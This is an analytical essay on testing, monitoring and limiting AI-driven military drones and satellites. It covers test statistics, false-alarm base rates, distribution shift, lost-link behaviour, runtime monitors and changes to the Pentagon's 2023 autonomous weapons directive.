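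Such measurements matter because Steckler estimates that the best object detectors available for onboard computers perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory counterparts. A manufacturer's accuracy figure is of little use unless it specifies the model version and the board.

### A satellite controller from simulation to orbit

Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, took one neural network through most of these stages and then compared the test results with a real flight. The network steered a satellite about the size of a large shoebox. It had to point a sensor in an assigned direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The network issued a series of target orientations, and the satellite's ordinary control system carried them out.

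The team trained the network in a simple simulation based on textbook equations. They looked for failures by testing systematic combinations of conditions and by running a search program to find situations the network handled badly. They then moved to a more detailed model of the particular satellite, and after that ran the network on the spacecraft's processor, connected to the simulated satellite. Finally, they added a duplicate of the satellite's control board, which drove real reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft. Before launch, the team ran thousands of tests in the simple simulation, ten on the processor and eight with the added hardware.

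The ten processor tests found two problems that had not shown up in the thousands of simulations. The network was sending new orientations too often, before the satellite had time to settle from the last manoeuvre, and the code that calculated the orientations contained an error. The second problem did not come from the network's training. A test that only fed the network recorded data and checked that it produced an output could well have missed both problems, and the team notes that spacecraft engineers often test this way.

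In orbit, the satellite behaved much as the ground tests indicated. Its orientation typically stayed within five degrees of the simulated one, with the largest differences just after big turns. The team reran the simulations after the flight using the satellite's actual starting position, so the match is a little closer than a forecast would have been. They explain that this position could not be known precisely enough days or weeks in advance, so the ground tests can predict trends and limits but not an exact path.

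About 1,250 seconds into the test, the sensor strayed more than 30 degrees from its assigned direction because the network was turning it away from the approaching Sun. This broke one of the mission's two requirements, but the sensor met the other throughout. Testers need to decide which requirement takes priority before they start counting failures, because that determines whether a flight like this one counts as a success.

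The case is good evidence that staged testing finds faults while they are still easy to fix. It is much less reassuring about a drone that picks out trucks, because the network received the satellite's orientation and the Sun's position as numbers and never had to interpret an image. The team skipped a stage in which robotic arms carry mock satellites around a laboratory to test cameras, mainly because the system had no camera-based perception. They also had not yet tested it with faulty sensors or actuators. Space is also unusually predictable, since the Sun can't be hidden as a truck can and orbital mechanics doesn't change with the seasons.

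Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap" that applies to drones too. Operators won't trust a system that has had little testing, and they won't give it much realistic testing until they trust it.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of its missions. The chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5 percent:

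(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, a run of *n* successes would have had less than a 5 percent chance.

Testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 missions. If the system fails once during testing, they need about 4,700 trials in total.

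| Trials | Upper bound after no failures | Upper bound after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 47% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

The figures for eight and 30 trials come from the exact formula, because the shortcut is too rough for small numbers of trials. Even if all eight of the satellite team's hardware tests had succeeded, they would have shown only that the failure rate was probably below 31 percent. The single successful strike at the BAE demonstration in Sweden rules out only failure rates above 95 percent. At ten field trials a day, 3,000 trials would take 300 days, assuming the developers changed nothing in the meantime. A failure rate of one in 1,000 may still be too high, because a force that flew 10,000 missions a month would have about ten failures a month.

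The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and testers can easily miss that they are not. At 30 frames a second, 3,000 frames are 100 seconds of video, perhaps of a single truck on a sunny road. If the detector recognises the truck in the first frame, it will probably recognise it in the rest, so the video is closer to one trial than to 3,000. Repeating an identical simulation adds even less, because most trained networks give the same output for the same input.

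Simulation can easily supply enough test runs, and the Department of Defense's guidebook envisages trillions of simulated scenarios. But 3,000 simulated runs without a failure put a bound on the failure rate in the simulator. That bound applies to real flights only as far as the simulator resembles the place where the drone will fly, and field data is needed to establish how close the resemblance is.

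Engineers can learn more from each trial by choosing conditions deliberately. Ten factors with five settings each have nearly ten million combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every possible pair of settings, such as low sun with snow. These tests efficiently find faults that need only two conditions to coincide, but they don't give a failure rate because they aren't a random sample of what the drone will meet. Programs that search for failures can also provide useful information, but engineers can't easily convert a search that finds none into a failure rate, for the same reason.

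### When most alarms are false

A detector can score well in tests and still be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose a district has 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them military, and the detector finds 95 percent of the military vehicles but wrongly flags 5 percent of the 980 civilian ones. It flags 19 military vehicles and 49 civilian ones, so only 19 of its 68 alarms, or about 28 percent, are right.

The general formula is Bayes' rule:

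share of alarms that are right = (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28

The false alarms outnumber the true ones because there are 49 times as many civilian vehicles as military ones. In a test set where half the vehicles are military, 95 percent of the same detector's alarms would be right. Developers often build test sets like this to get enough examples of the rare class. They can then estimate the two error rates well, but to know how often an alarm will be right on a real road, they also need to know how common military vehicles are there. That proportion can change greatly within an hour's drive.

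A person reviewing the pictures can use the 68 alarms as a shortlist and may reject most of the 49 false alarms. A weapon that attacked every vehicle it flagged would attack 49 civilian vehicles and 19 military ones. To make 95 percent of alarms right in this district, the developers would have to cut false alarms from 5 percent of civilian vehicles to about 0.1 percent. To confirm that rate by the rule of 3/*n*, they would need to test the detector on about 3,000 different civilian vehicles without a false alarm.

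Requiring the detector to flag the same vehicle twice would cut false alarms from 5 to 0.25 percent only if the errors were independent. A tractor with a long pipe on its trailer will probably look like a gun in the second frame for the same reason as in the first, so the second check removes fewer false alarms than that.

### Conditions the tests did not cover

The example kept the detector's error rates fixed at 95 and 5 percent. In practice, they also change under distribution shift, when the drone encounters images unlike those in its training and test data.

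A detector trained in summer may have learned to find dark green shapes on brown fields, but in winter both the shapes and the fields can be white. Targets and backgrounds also look different in forest, desert and city. Armies change their equipment too. Crews in Ukraine have welded metal cages over their tanks, which altered the outline that a detector would look for. Colijn and Podar mention new uniforms, which could make it harder to tell combatants from civilians. Their paper argues for regulation and contains no measurements, but it is well established that such changes in appearance can cause a detector to make mistakes. Some distinctions are difficult in any season. Steckler gives the example of a destroyed vehicle and a working one, which can look nearly the same from above.

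Trials in old conditions put no bound on the failure rate in new ones. Suppose a drone completes 3,000 independent trials in summer without a failure, so its summer failure rate is probably below 0.1 percent. If a tenth of its later missions take place in snow and it fails in 20 percent of those, its overall failure rate is at least 2 percent, or 20 times the summer bound. That bound was calculated correctly, but summer trials provide no information about performance in snow, however many are run.

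An enemy makes the problem worse by choosing the conditions. Steckler describes how Russian and Ukrainian forces have misled surveillance with inflatable and plywood decoys, fake bunkers, smokescreens and cloaks that hide body heat. US Marines once got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. China is reportedly training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare". A weakness that shows up in one test image out of 10,000 hardly affects an average score, but once an opponent has found it, it may show up on every mission. The failure rate that matters then is the one under the worst conditions the enemy can arrange, which random sampling estimates poorly.

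Unlike the weather, adversaries react to the drone. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, spoke at the launch of a report on AI testing. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he warned that rushing systems into the field to beat China is risky, because some will not work as intended and adversaries will try to counter them.

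Tests that omit an expected threat can leave a drone unprepared for it. According to Steckler, limited initial testing left the Switchblade, a small attack drone, unprepared for the electronic warfare in Ukraine, and it underperformed there. The failure was in testing against jamming and is not evidence about image recognition, but it is relevant because jamming is the main reason for putting models on board.

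Testers can reduce the risk by deliberately leaving some conditions out of the training data. For example, they might train a detector without winter images, then measure how much worse it performs in winter. The Atlantic Council, in work supported by AI suppliers, wants the US military to test AI against battlefield conditions absent from its training data. In Germany, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Software-Defined Defence* that methods proven in cars and factories need testing under jamming and attack before armed forces rely on them, and they propose establishing such tests by 2027. Tests like these show whether a model tends to cope with unfamiliar conditions, but they can't guarantee that it will cope with the next ones it meets.

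### What operating data adds

When a model runs on a remote server, every mission can also be a test. The owner can keep each frame and the model's answer, and have people check a random sample every week. If the error rate rises after the first snow, the owner will know within days. A fleet of 100 drones, each making ten flights a day, produces 3,000 flights in three days, all under current conditions. These flights count as trials only if somebody checks the answers, because an unnoticed mistake looks the same as a success.

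Waymo, the robotaxi company, has a dataset of more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars will operate, and it still uses remote staff to guide cars through difficult situations. Steckler points out that nothing comparable exists for military systems sent to unfamiliar and complicated places.

An onboard model with a weak data link sends back only short reports, which leave out the errors testers most need to see. If the detector misses a person beside a truck, the report lists only the truck, and nothing in it prompts anyone to ask for the full image. A recording on the drone would show the mistake, but a one-way attack drone destroys its recording. If only surviving reconnaissance drones bring back data, engineers will learn mostly about the flights that went well.

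More data would not help unless armed forces also organised it. Steckler reports that an official on the US Navy's AI task force for surface ships spoke of capturing "miniscule percentages" of the data that warships produce. In 2024, the manager of an Army AI project described its data as scattered and unlabelled. Retraining on new examples can also introduce faults. When developers trained autonomous cars on crash data, the cars swerved so sharply that they crashed more often.

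Ukraine uses the front line as a testing ground. It has cut the time for testing and approving uncrewed systems from between one and two years to as little as two weeks, and units drop drones that disappoint them. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," one soldier told Steckler. This works well for cheap piloted drones, because the pilot sees most failures on the screen and usually loses only the drone, but less well for a weapon that selects its own targets while out of contact. Such a weapon's failures may injure people who never agreed to take part in the trial, and its operators may not find out.

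### Who tests American weapons

The US armed services test their own weapons. A separate Pentagon office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), sets policy for these tests, oversees the major ones and reports to Congress. US law requires field testing "under realistic combat conditions" to find out whether typical military users can use a weapon effectively.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed weapons delivery, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

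Sources differ on the number of authorised posts. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 civilian positions before the order, while the table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, adds up to 89. Both report a cut to 30 and a partial recovery to 45. By January 2026 the cyber team had nine of its original ten posts, but the land warfare team had only five of 19.

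The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and the office decided that others no longer needed its attention, so staff cuts don't account for the whole drop. The list covered few fast-track projects, though many new drones could take that route. In February 2026 it included 15 of about 110 efforts under the main accelerated procedure. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Staff told GAO of gaps in electronic warfare in particular. The office should check how a drone behaves under jamming, but it may have few people who can judge the results.

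GAO concluded that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify one that already has, and the services still have their own test teams. Hegseth argues that slow delivery is also dangerous, and that the Pentagon should accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce risk in combat. This can be right for a country under attack. The argument is weaker for a weapon whose mistakes are hard to observe in combat, because the Pentagon won't learn much about them by fielding it early.

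By August 2026 the office had also removed its annual reports from its public website, including ones that had been available for years, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. An official said adversaries could use AI to compile a profile of American weaknesses from the reports. That concern is reasonable for some details, but the law requires the office to publish the annual reports, and two senior Democrats in Congress have demanded an explanation.

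Most proposals for better testing predate the cuts or do not address them. *Safe and Effective*, published in March 2025 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors a common set of validated simulation tools, so that each project does not build its own. It also recommends bringing testers in while designers can still change the system cheaply. Contracts would require companies to disclose which parts of a product use AI that is hard to test. Otherwise testers may not realise that a component contains a learned model, a problem the think tank calls "hidden AI".

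CNAS also suggests revising the safety rules for tests. These rules developed around crewed aircraft, but a crash without a crew puts fewer lives at risk. Looser rules could allow many more flights, which testers badly need because of the 3/*n* rule. In a second report, CNAS (2025) called for coordinated testing of autonomous systems that have to work together, in live exercises as well as simulations. GAO has urged the Pentagon to test in repeated cycles and involve testers earlier. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. These ideas are sensible, but most require experienced testers.

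### Ships on open water

Some onboard models don't face billions of combinations. A model that detects ships in satellite images of the open sea works against a fairly plain background, with no buildings, trees or parked cars. Large ships must broadcast their identity and position by radio, so testers can check many of the model's answers against an independent record. A satellite also passes over the same shipping lanes repeatedly and can send down a random sample of full images for people to inspect. If the model misses a ship, the model's owner loses some data but nobody gets hurt.

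Onboard AI can be tested if the claims made about it are narrow enough. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices. They concluded that these practices cannot support broad claims about how AI agents that plan and use tools will behave, but can support narrower ones if the methods are mature and the mission has clear limits. The review deliberately left out simpler models such as detectors, but the same reasoning applies to them. Testers could check the claim that a model "finds 80 percent of ships longer than 50 metres in clear daylight images of open water", but not the claim that it "finds military targets", at least not without a long list of places, seasons and disguises.

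The sea makes testing easier only for some tasks. A self-steering boat must also avoid whales, and Austin Gray of the boat builder Blue Water Autonomy told Steckler that uncrewed vessels still detect them less well than people do, because there is too little training data. Near a coast, piers, rocks and small boats clutter the background. Even far out, telling a warship from a trawler is much harder than telling a ship from water, and the base-rate problem returns when most of the ships in view are civilian. Results from open water also stop being relevant if the platform drifts into a harbour, so the narrow claim depends on whatever keeps the platform inside the area where testers checked it.

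## What limits the platform once no one can reach it

If a boat tested on open water loses its link and drifts towards a harbour, only software already on board can turn it round. People therefore have to set the boat's limits before departure, by choosing how it will react to a lost link, where and for how long it may operate, and which separate program may overrule its model. A clock and a position estimate are enough to enforce some of these limits. Others, including those that protect civilians most directly, depend on the same kind of model that they are meant to restrain.

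### When the link drops

A platform usually detects a lost link by counting the seconds since the last valid message. Radio links often drop out for a moment, so designers set a delay before the platform reacts. A drone flying at 20 metres a second with a five-second delay covers 100 metres before it reacts. It then follows the response its designers and operators have set.

| Behaviour | Who chose the object attacked | What has to work on board |
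|---|---|---|
| Return to a set point | No attack | Position estimate and autopilot |
| Wait for the link to come back | No attack while waiting | The same, plus a battery check |
| Abort: land, ditch or disarm | No attack | A dependable way to land or disarm |
| Continue to a selected target | The operator, before the link dropped | A tracker that stays on the same object |
| Search for a new target | The machine | A detector that can tell targets from everything else |

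Civilian drones typically return or land when they lose contact. Returning is harder on a battlefield, because jamming may also have blocked satellite navigation and left the drone with an increasingly inaccurate estimate of where home is. Waiting only postpones the choice, since an aircraft's battery soon runs low.

If a drone is programmed to continue to a selected target after losing its link, the operator's choice of target stands, but the operator can no longer change it or call off the attack. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could pursue a selected target after losing the link, according to Just Security, though operators flew most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive. A drone flying at 20 metres a second that loses its link 500 metres from the target will fly for 25 seconds before reaching it. An ambulance might pull up beside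 the target in that time, but the situation will usually be much as the operator last saw it. The longer the drone flies after the operator chooses the target, the more likely it is that the situation has changed and the choice is no longer sound.

When a drone searches for a new target, people no longer choose the target, although they may have set limits on the search. Such weapons are not new. Wood and colleagues mention the LRASM, an American anti-ship missile that can pick out specific targets from a group of vessels.

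A drone that continues toward a selected target can end up searching for a new one without anyone intending it. Suppose the selected truck disappears behind trees. At 36 kilometres an hour, it can be up to 30 metres away after three seconds and 600 metres away after a minute. If the drone finds a truck within a few metres of the predicted spot, it is probably the right one, but after a minute the drone may be picking any truck it sees. Designers can limit this by giving the tracker only a few seconds to find its target again before the drone aborts.

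If a drone is set to search for targets whenever it loses its link, an enemy jammer or a hill that blocks the signal can remove the human from the targeting decision. But if drones are set to return home instead, a cheap jammer could turn back every attacking drone. Wood and colleagues describe a product from the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones that addresses this problem with precise targeting after communications fail. A tracker that stays on a target the pilot has already marked would meet much of that need without letting the drone choose another one.

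### Decisions made before launch

An operator who can't approve individual attacks can still restrict the mission by time, area and class of object, and can specify conditions that make the drone abort. The operator then approves a set of circumstances instead of a particular target, using the information available at launch.

A time limit is the easiest to enforce because it needs only an onboard clock, which jamming can't affect. It also stops a drone from acting on information that is hours old.

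An area limit also depends on the drone's position estimate, which drifts without satellite navigation. If the error is 2 percent of the distance flown, it reaches 200 metres after ten kilometres. To be sure of staying inside a square two kilometres on each side, the drone would then have to keep its estimated position at least 200 metres from every edge, which leaves 64 percent of the area. The usable area shrinks as the error grows, and at some point the drone should abort because it can no longer determine whether it is inside.

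Limiting the platform to certain classes of target works only if the model labels objects correctly. If only tanks are permitted, ordinary code can reliably block an attack on anything the model hasn't labelled as a tank, but this check won't stop an attack on a bus mislabelled as a tank. The limit helps most when the permitted targets look unlike anything civilian, as large warships do, and least when they include pickup trucks.

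Abort conditions also differ in how much they depend on the model. A drone can measure its battery level, its speed and the uncertainty in its position. But an instruction to abort if people are standing near the target works only if the model detects them, and the MCAQ-YOLO experiments found that compression can make a detector miss people sooner than rigid objects.

The operator's knowledge of the area matters as much as the software. If the drone is confined to an empty firing range, there are few objects it could attack by mistake, but an area of the same size around a market town contains many that the model must distinguish from targets.

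### How exposure adds up

Let *q* be the chance that a drone wrongly attacks a non-target that comes into view, and *n* the number of non-targets it sees. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

On a road with 60 civilian vehicles an hour, a drone that watches for five minutes sees about five of them, and one that watches for 50 minutes sees about 50. If the chance of an error is 1 percent for each vehicle, the chance of at least one error is about 5 percent with five vehicles and about 39 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) with 50.

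| Non-targets seen | Error rate of 1% | Error rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 39% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

Cutting the number of objects by a factor of ten reduces the risk about as much as cutting the model's error rate by the same factor, and it can be much easier. Showing that an error rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 independent trials without an error, while shortening the search requires only a different setting and a commander willing to accept that the drone may find nothing.

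The calculation assumes that the drone, or the group it belongs to, keeps searching until it has seen all the objects. A one-way attack drone stops at its first attack, and it may find a real target early. Suppose there is one real target among the 50 other vehicles, it is equally likely to appear at any point in the sequence, and the drone always recognises it. The chance of a wrong attack on each flight then falls to about 21 percent.

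The 1 percent also has to apply to the whole time an object is in view. If a detector had an independent 1 percent chance of triggering an attack on a harmless vehicle in each frame, it would have a 78 percent chance of doing so within five seconds of video at 30 frames a second.

Errors are rarely independent in practice. At the extreme, a model might identify every object correctly on 99 flights out of 100 and misidentify every object on the other because of unusual glare. Its average error rate would still be 1 percent per object, but the chance of at least one wrong attack per flight would be 1 percent instead of 39. But on the bad flight, a drone able to attack repeatedly could hit every vehicle in view, and other drones running the same model would probably fail at the same time. The formula describes the risk of a typical mission reasonably well when errors come mostly from odd individual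 vehicles, but it badly understates how many errors can happen together when they come from the weather or the season.

### A simple program that can overrule a complex one

Engineers who can't show that a complex program is safe often add a simple backup controller. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes this design. The complex program normally controls the machine. A separate program, the runtime monitor, repeatedly checks whether the backup could still keep the machine safe if it took over at that moment, and switches control to the backup just before it would be too late.

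Suppose a drone must not cross a straight boundary. At 20 metres a second in a 30-degree bank, it turns in a circle with a radius of about 71 metres, so if it is heading straight for the boundary, it has to start turning at least that far away. A half-second delay adds 10 metres and a possible position error of 50 metres adds 50 more, so the monitor has to take over about 130 metres before the boundary. The calculation uses only position, speed, heading and the boundary's coordinates, so it works regardless of why the model was steering towards the boundary. A program that performs this calculation can be short enough for engineers to test thoroughly or even prove correct.

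The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement on F-16 fighters since 2014. A program compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the program rolls it upright and pulls up, then gives control back to the pilot. It has saved more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness.

The X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, is the best-known test of this approach with machine learning. In September 2023, learned software flew it in mock dogfights against a fighter with a human pilot, and DARPA reported that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Over 21 test flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. They could do this largely because the X-62A has a protective layer that disconnects the experimental software and hands control to a safety pilot when the aircraft exceeds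 set limits. The safety pilots could also disconnect the software themselves, but DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights.

That is good evidence that simple limits can contain a complex learned controller in flight. But the fallback was a trained pilot in the cockpit. A drone without a link has nobody on board or on the ground who can take over, so its backup has to be another program, as in the F-16's ground-avoidance system. The backup for the decision to attack can be very simple, because a drone can just not attack, while an aircraft can't as easily stop flying, but it is hard to know when to switch to the backup.

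Aviation bodies have included runtime monitoring in their guidance. ASTM International, a standards organisation, published a method for it, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency went further in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, asking developers to monitor whether a model's inputs are within the range and distribution for which they have established its performance, and to alert users when they are not. The agency followed this with its first set of formal regulatory proposals in November 2025. A program can often check the range easily by comparing altitude or image brightness with fixed limits, but to check the distribution it must recognise that an image is unlike the training data even when every individual measurement looks normal.

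### A boundary has coordinates, a civilian does not

A monitor can enforce "stay inside this area" by comparing the drone's position with the area's boundary. No sensor on a drone measures whether a vehicle is civilian, so the monitor would need another way to find that out before it could check the model's label. If a short, provably correct program could do that, the drone would not need the model.

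Simple checks can still catch some mistakes. If the permitted target is nine metres long and the object measures five, the monitor can block the attack. It can also block an attack on a "ship" whose position is well inland or a "tank" travelling at 120 kilometres an hour. These checks only rule out labels that can't be right, so a lorry of the same size and speed as the target will pass.

A second neural network could check the first, ideally using a different sensor, such as a thermal camera. But two networks trained on similar images tend to fail on similar vehicles, just as a single detector tends to repeat its mistake in the next frame. A different sensor makes shared errors less likely, but both networks may still flag a tractor with a hot engine as suspicious.

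Even a perfect classifier may not be able to determine from appearance whether a vehicle is a lawful target. The same pickup can carry fighters in the morning and a family in the afternoon. Its legal status depends partly on how people are using it, which may not be visible from above.

### Inputs the model has not seen before

A monitor that can't check whether a label is right might still detect that the model's input is unfamiliar and make the drone abort. The model's own confidence score is a poor guide for this. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2017), Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, and it classified the noise as digits with an average confidence of 91 percent. Confidence did tend to be lower for errors and unfamiliar images, so the score is somewhat informative, but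 it is not the probability that the answer is right.

Object detectors have the same weakness. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues found in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (2020) that detectors often label unknown objects as one of their known classes, sometimes with very high confidence. Almost everything in a village is an unknown object for a drone with three target classes, so its detector could label some of those objects as targets.

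Researchers have developed better methods, some of which compare the network's internal activity on a new image with its activity on the training images. They often measure a method by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar image a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing scores 50 percent. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared many methods on a large image collection. The best methods that needed no retraining scored about 96 percent when the unfamiliar images were very different from the familiar ones, but such methods reached only about 78 percent when the images were similar. When set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, they also accepted more than half of the similar but unfamiliar ones.

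The hard cases in this benchmark are the most like those a drone would face. It is easy to tell a flower from a tank, but it may not be easy to tell an unfamiliar make of farm machine from one.

Suppose a monitor stops 40 percent of wrong attacks. With 50 non-targets in view, the chance of at least one wrong attack falls from 39 to 26 percent. Keeping the drone away from 45 of them would lower it to 5 percent, even without the monitor. The monitor is worth having, but even on a fairly generous estimate it reduces the risk less than a tighter limit on time or area would.

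It also misses errors on familiar objects. A model trained on hundreds of civilian lorries may still mistake one for a missile carrier, even when nothing about the image looks new.

A large training set is weak reassurance that a platform will work properly once no one can reach it. A South Korean anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, can lock on to fixed targets in an emergency without its operator, and its makers trained it on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this would amount to between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of continuous video. The comparison is crude, because the developers probably chose the frames for variety. That variety matters more than the number of frames, since even 800,000 frames would include no snow if they were all recorded in one summer.

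### What the Pentagon requires when communications fail

In 2012 a Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only what an operator has selected. Designers had to ensure that such a weapon on an uncrewed platform would not, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", select and attack anything an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone that lost its link could still return, wait, abort or continue to its selected target.

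Developers who wanted a weapon outside the rule could still apply for senior review, the two-stage approval that most autonomous weapons need. But they could not put such a drone through the ordinary process as a semi-autonomous weapon.

The Department of Defense omitted the sentence when it reissued the directive in January 2023, but other provisions now cover much of what it required. A semi-autonomous weapon is still defined as one intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected, whether or not it has a communications link. The new text also makes clear that a weapon with any autonomous mode needs senior review, apart from certain exemptions, mainly for defensive and non-lethal systems. A drone designed to find and attack targets on its own when jammed has such a mode, so if the design is openly declared, the outcome is nearly the same as under the 2012 version.

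The 2023 version also adds limits for all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whereas the 2012 version explicitly limited only time. A weapon must now complete its attack within a time frame, an area and other relevant constraints that match its commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator before continuing. Without a link, it can only end the attack. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, concluded in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the department can't field autonomous weapons "that are unbounded in time and geography". Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty restricting these weapons, welcomed the additional limits.

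The limits on area and time still leave gaps. The directive sets no maximum for either, so a commander can intend a large area and a long search. A jammed drone that attacks the wrong truck also stays within both limits if it does so inside the area and before the deadline, which is exactly the case the 2012 sentence applied to.

The old rule was also easier to test. An inspector could cut the link during a trial and see whether the weapon chose any new targets. The 2023 categories depend on what a weapon is *intended* to do. If a drone's software can search for targets but its unit's orders forbid searching, the manufacturer can describe the drone as semi-autonomous. The inspector then has to judge whether orders and settings will still prevent searches when the drone loses contact. Developers must still test for failures, and the definition of failure includes jamming and degraded communications.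 But tests that once had to "ensure" certain results now have to "provide sufficient confidence" in them, which Scharre calls a softer requirement.

Senior review is therefore an important safeguard, but there is little public record of its use. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. After the Pentagon reissued the directive, officials declined to discuss individual weapons. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Scharre points out that any one of the reviewing officials can now request a waiver, whereas the 2012 text appeared to require all of them to do so.

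The meaning of "operator" has caused a smaller dispute. The 2012 text referred to additional *human* operator input, and the 2023 text drops the word "human". *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* argues that this could eventually allow an artificial system to supply the input, because the directive defines an operator as a "person", which can legally include a company that acts through AI. Scharre reads the same definition as ruling out "bots controlling bots". His reading is more natural, since a company doesn't ordinarily operate a drone the way a pilot does, but keeping the word "human" would have avoided the question.

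### Defensive weapons without a supervisor

The reissue loosened the rules more clearly for some defensive weapons. The 2012 directive exempted certain human-supervised weapons from senior review if they protected a crewed platform or a staffed installation against a sudden or overwhelming attack. Scharre explains that the weapon had to be in the same place as people, who could physically shut it down if it malfunctioned. Since 2023, a networked weapon can qualify for the exemption even if it is not located with those people.

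Breaking Defense interprets the directive as allowing a supervised weapon to fire even when the network has failed and nobody is on site. The directive doesn't state this outright, but it defines a supervised weapon as one designed to let operators intervene, and it has no specific rule that the weapon must stop when they no longer can. The limits on time and area still apply. An automatic defence that keeps working could save lives if an enemy jams the network just before a missile attack. With nobody there to switch it off, it could also repeat the mistakes of 2003, when Patriot air-defence batteries fired in error.

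Another new exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment, not people. Scharre notes that it doesn't require the attack to be sudden or overwhelming. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "defending" could cover almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory. Limiting the exemption to equipment also protects people less than it seems to, because enemy tanks tend to have people inside, as the article points out. The exemption still requires an operator who can supervise the weapon. If designers expect the vehicle to be out of contact for most of its mission, the weapon may be equipped for supervision, but the operator would be unable to supervise it most of the time.

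### Why the sentence disappeared

The Pentagon's published explanations are too general to account for the missing sentence. Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* attributed the reissue to changes in technology, the department's structure and the security environment. Michael Horowitz, then the responsible Pentagon official, said the aim was to clarify the language and that this was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* quotes him as saying that every change answered one or more questions about the old text, but he did not identify the question behind the missing sentence.

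Human Rights Watch did obtain a reason for a different deletion, the removal of the word "control" from the 2012 text's repeated phrase "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". An official said the department did this for technical accuracy. The phrase concerns someone else taking over a weapon, so the explanation doesn't cover the rule about lost communications.

Officials most likely dropped the sentence because they thought it was redundant. If a semi-autonomous weapon can by definition attack only selected targets, a separate rule for jammed weapons adds little on paper. Scharre's line-by-line commentary covers only the most significant changes and doesn't mention the omission, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. The sentence was only partly redundant, though, because it required weapons to be designed to stay within this limit, while the definition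 describes only what they are intended to do.

### Tanks that scatter before the drones arrive

The definition now matters more, and it depends largely on the phrase "specific target group". Scharre considers the 2023 definition of that phrase the most significant clarification in the directive. A group must be "discrete", so a type of tank does not qualify.

In Just Security's example of the scattered tanks, a brigade orders an attack on a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The order fits the definition almost word for word, but the formation has broken up by the time the swarm arrives.

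The ten tanks a commander selected would remain selected wherever they went only if the drones could recognise them, and a detector that labels objects by type can't distinguish them from ten others of the same model. In practice, the swarm would attack any tank of that type it found, which the definition excludes. Limiting the search area doesn't solve this, because the definition makes no exception for a type of target within an area.

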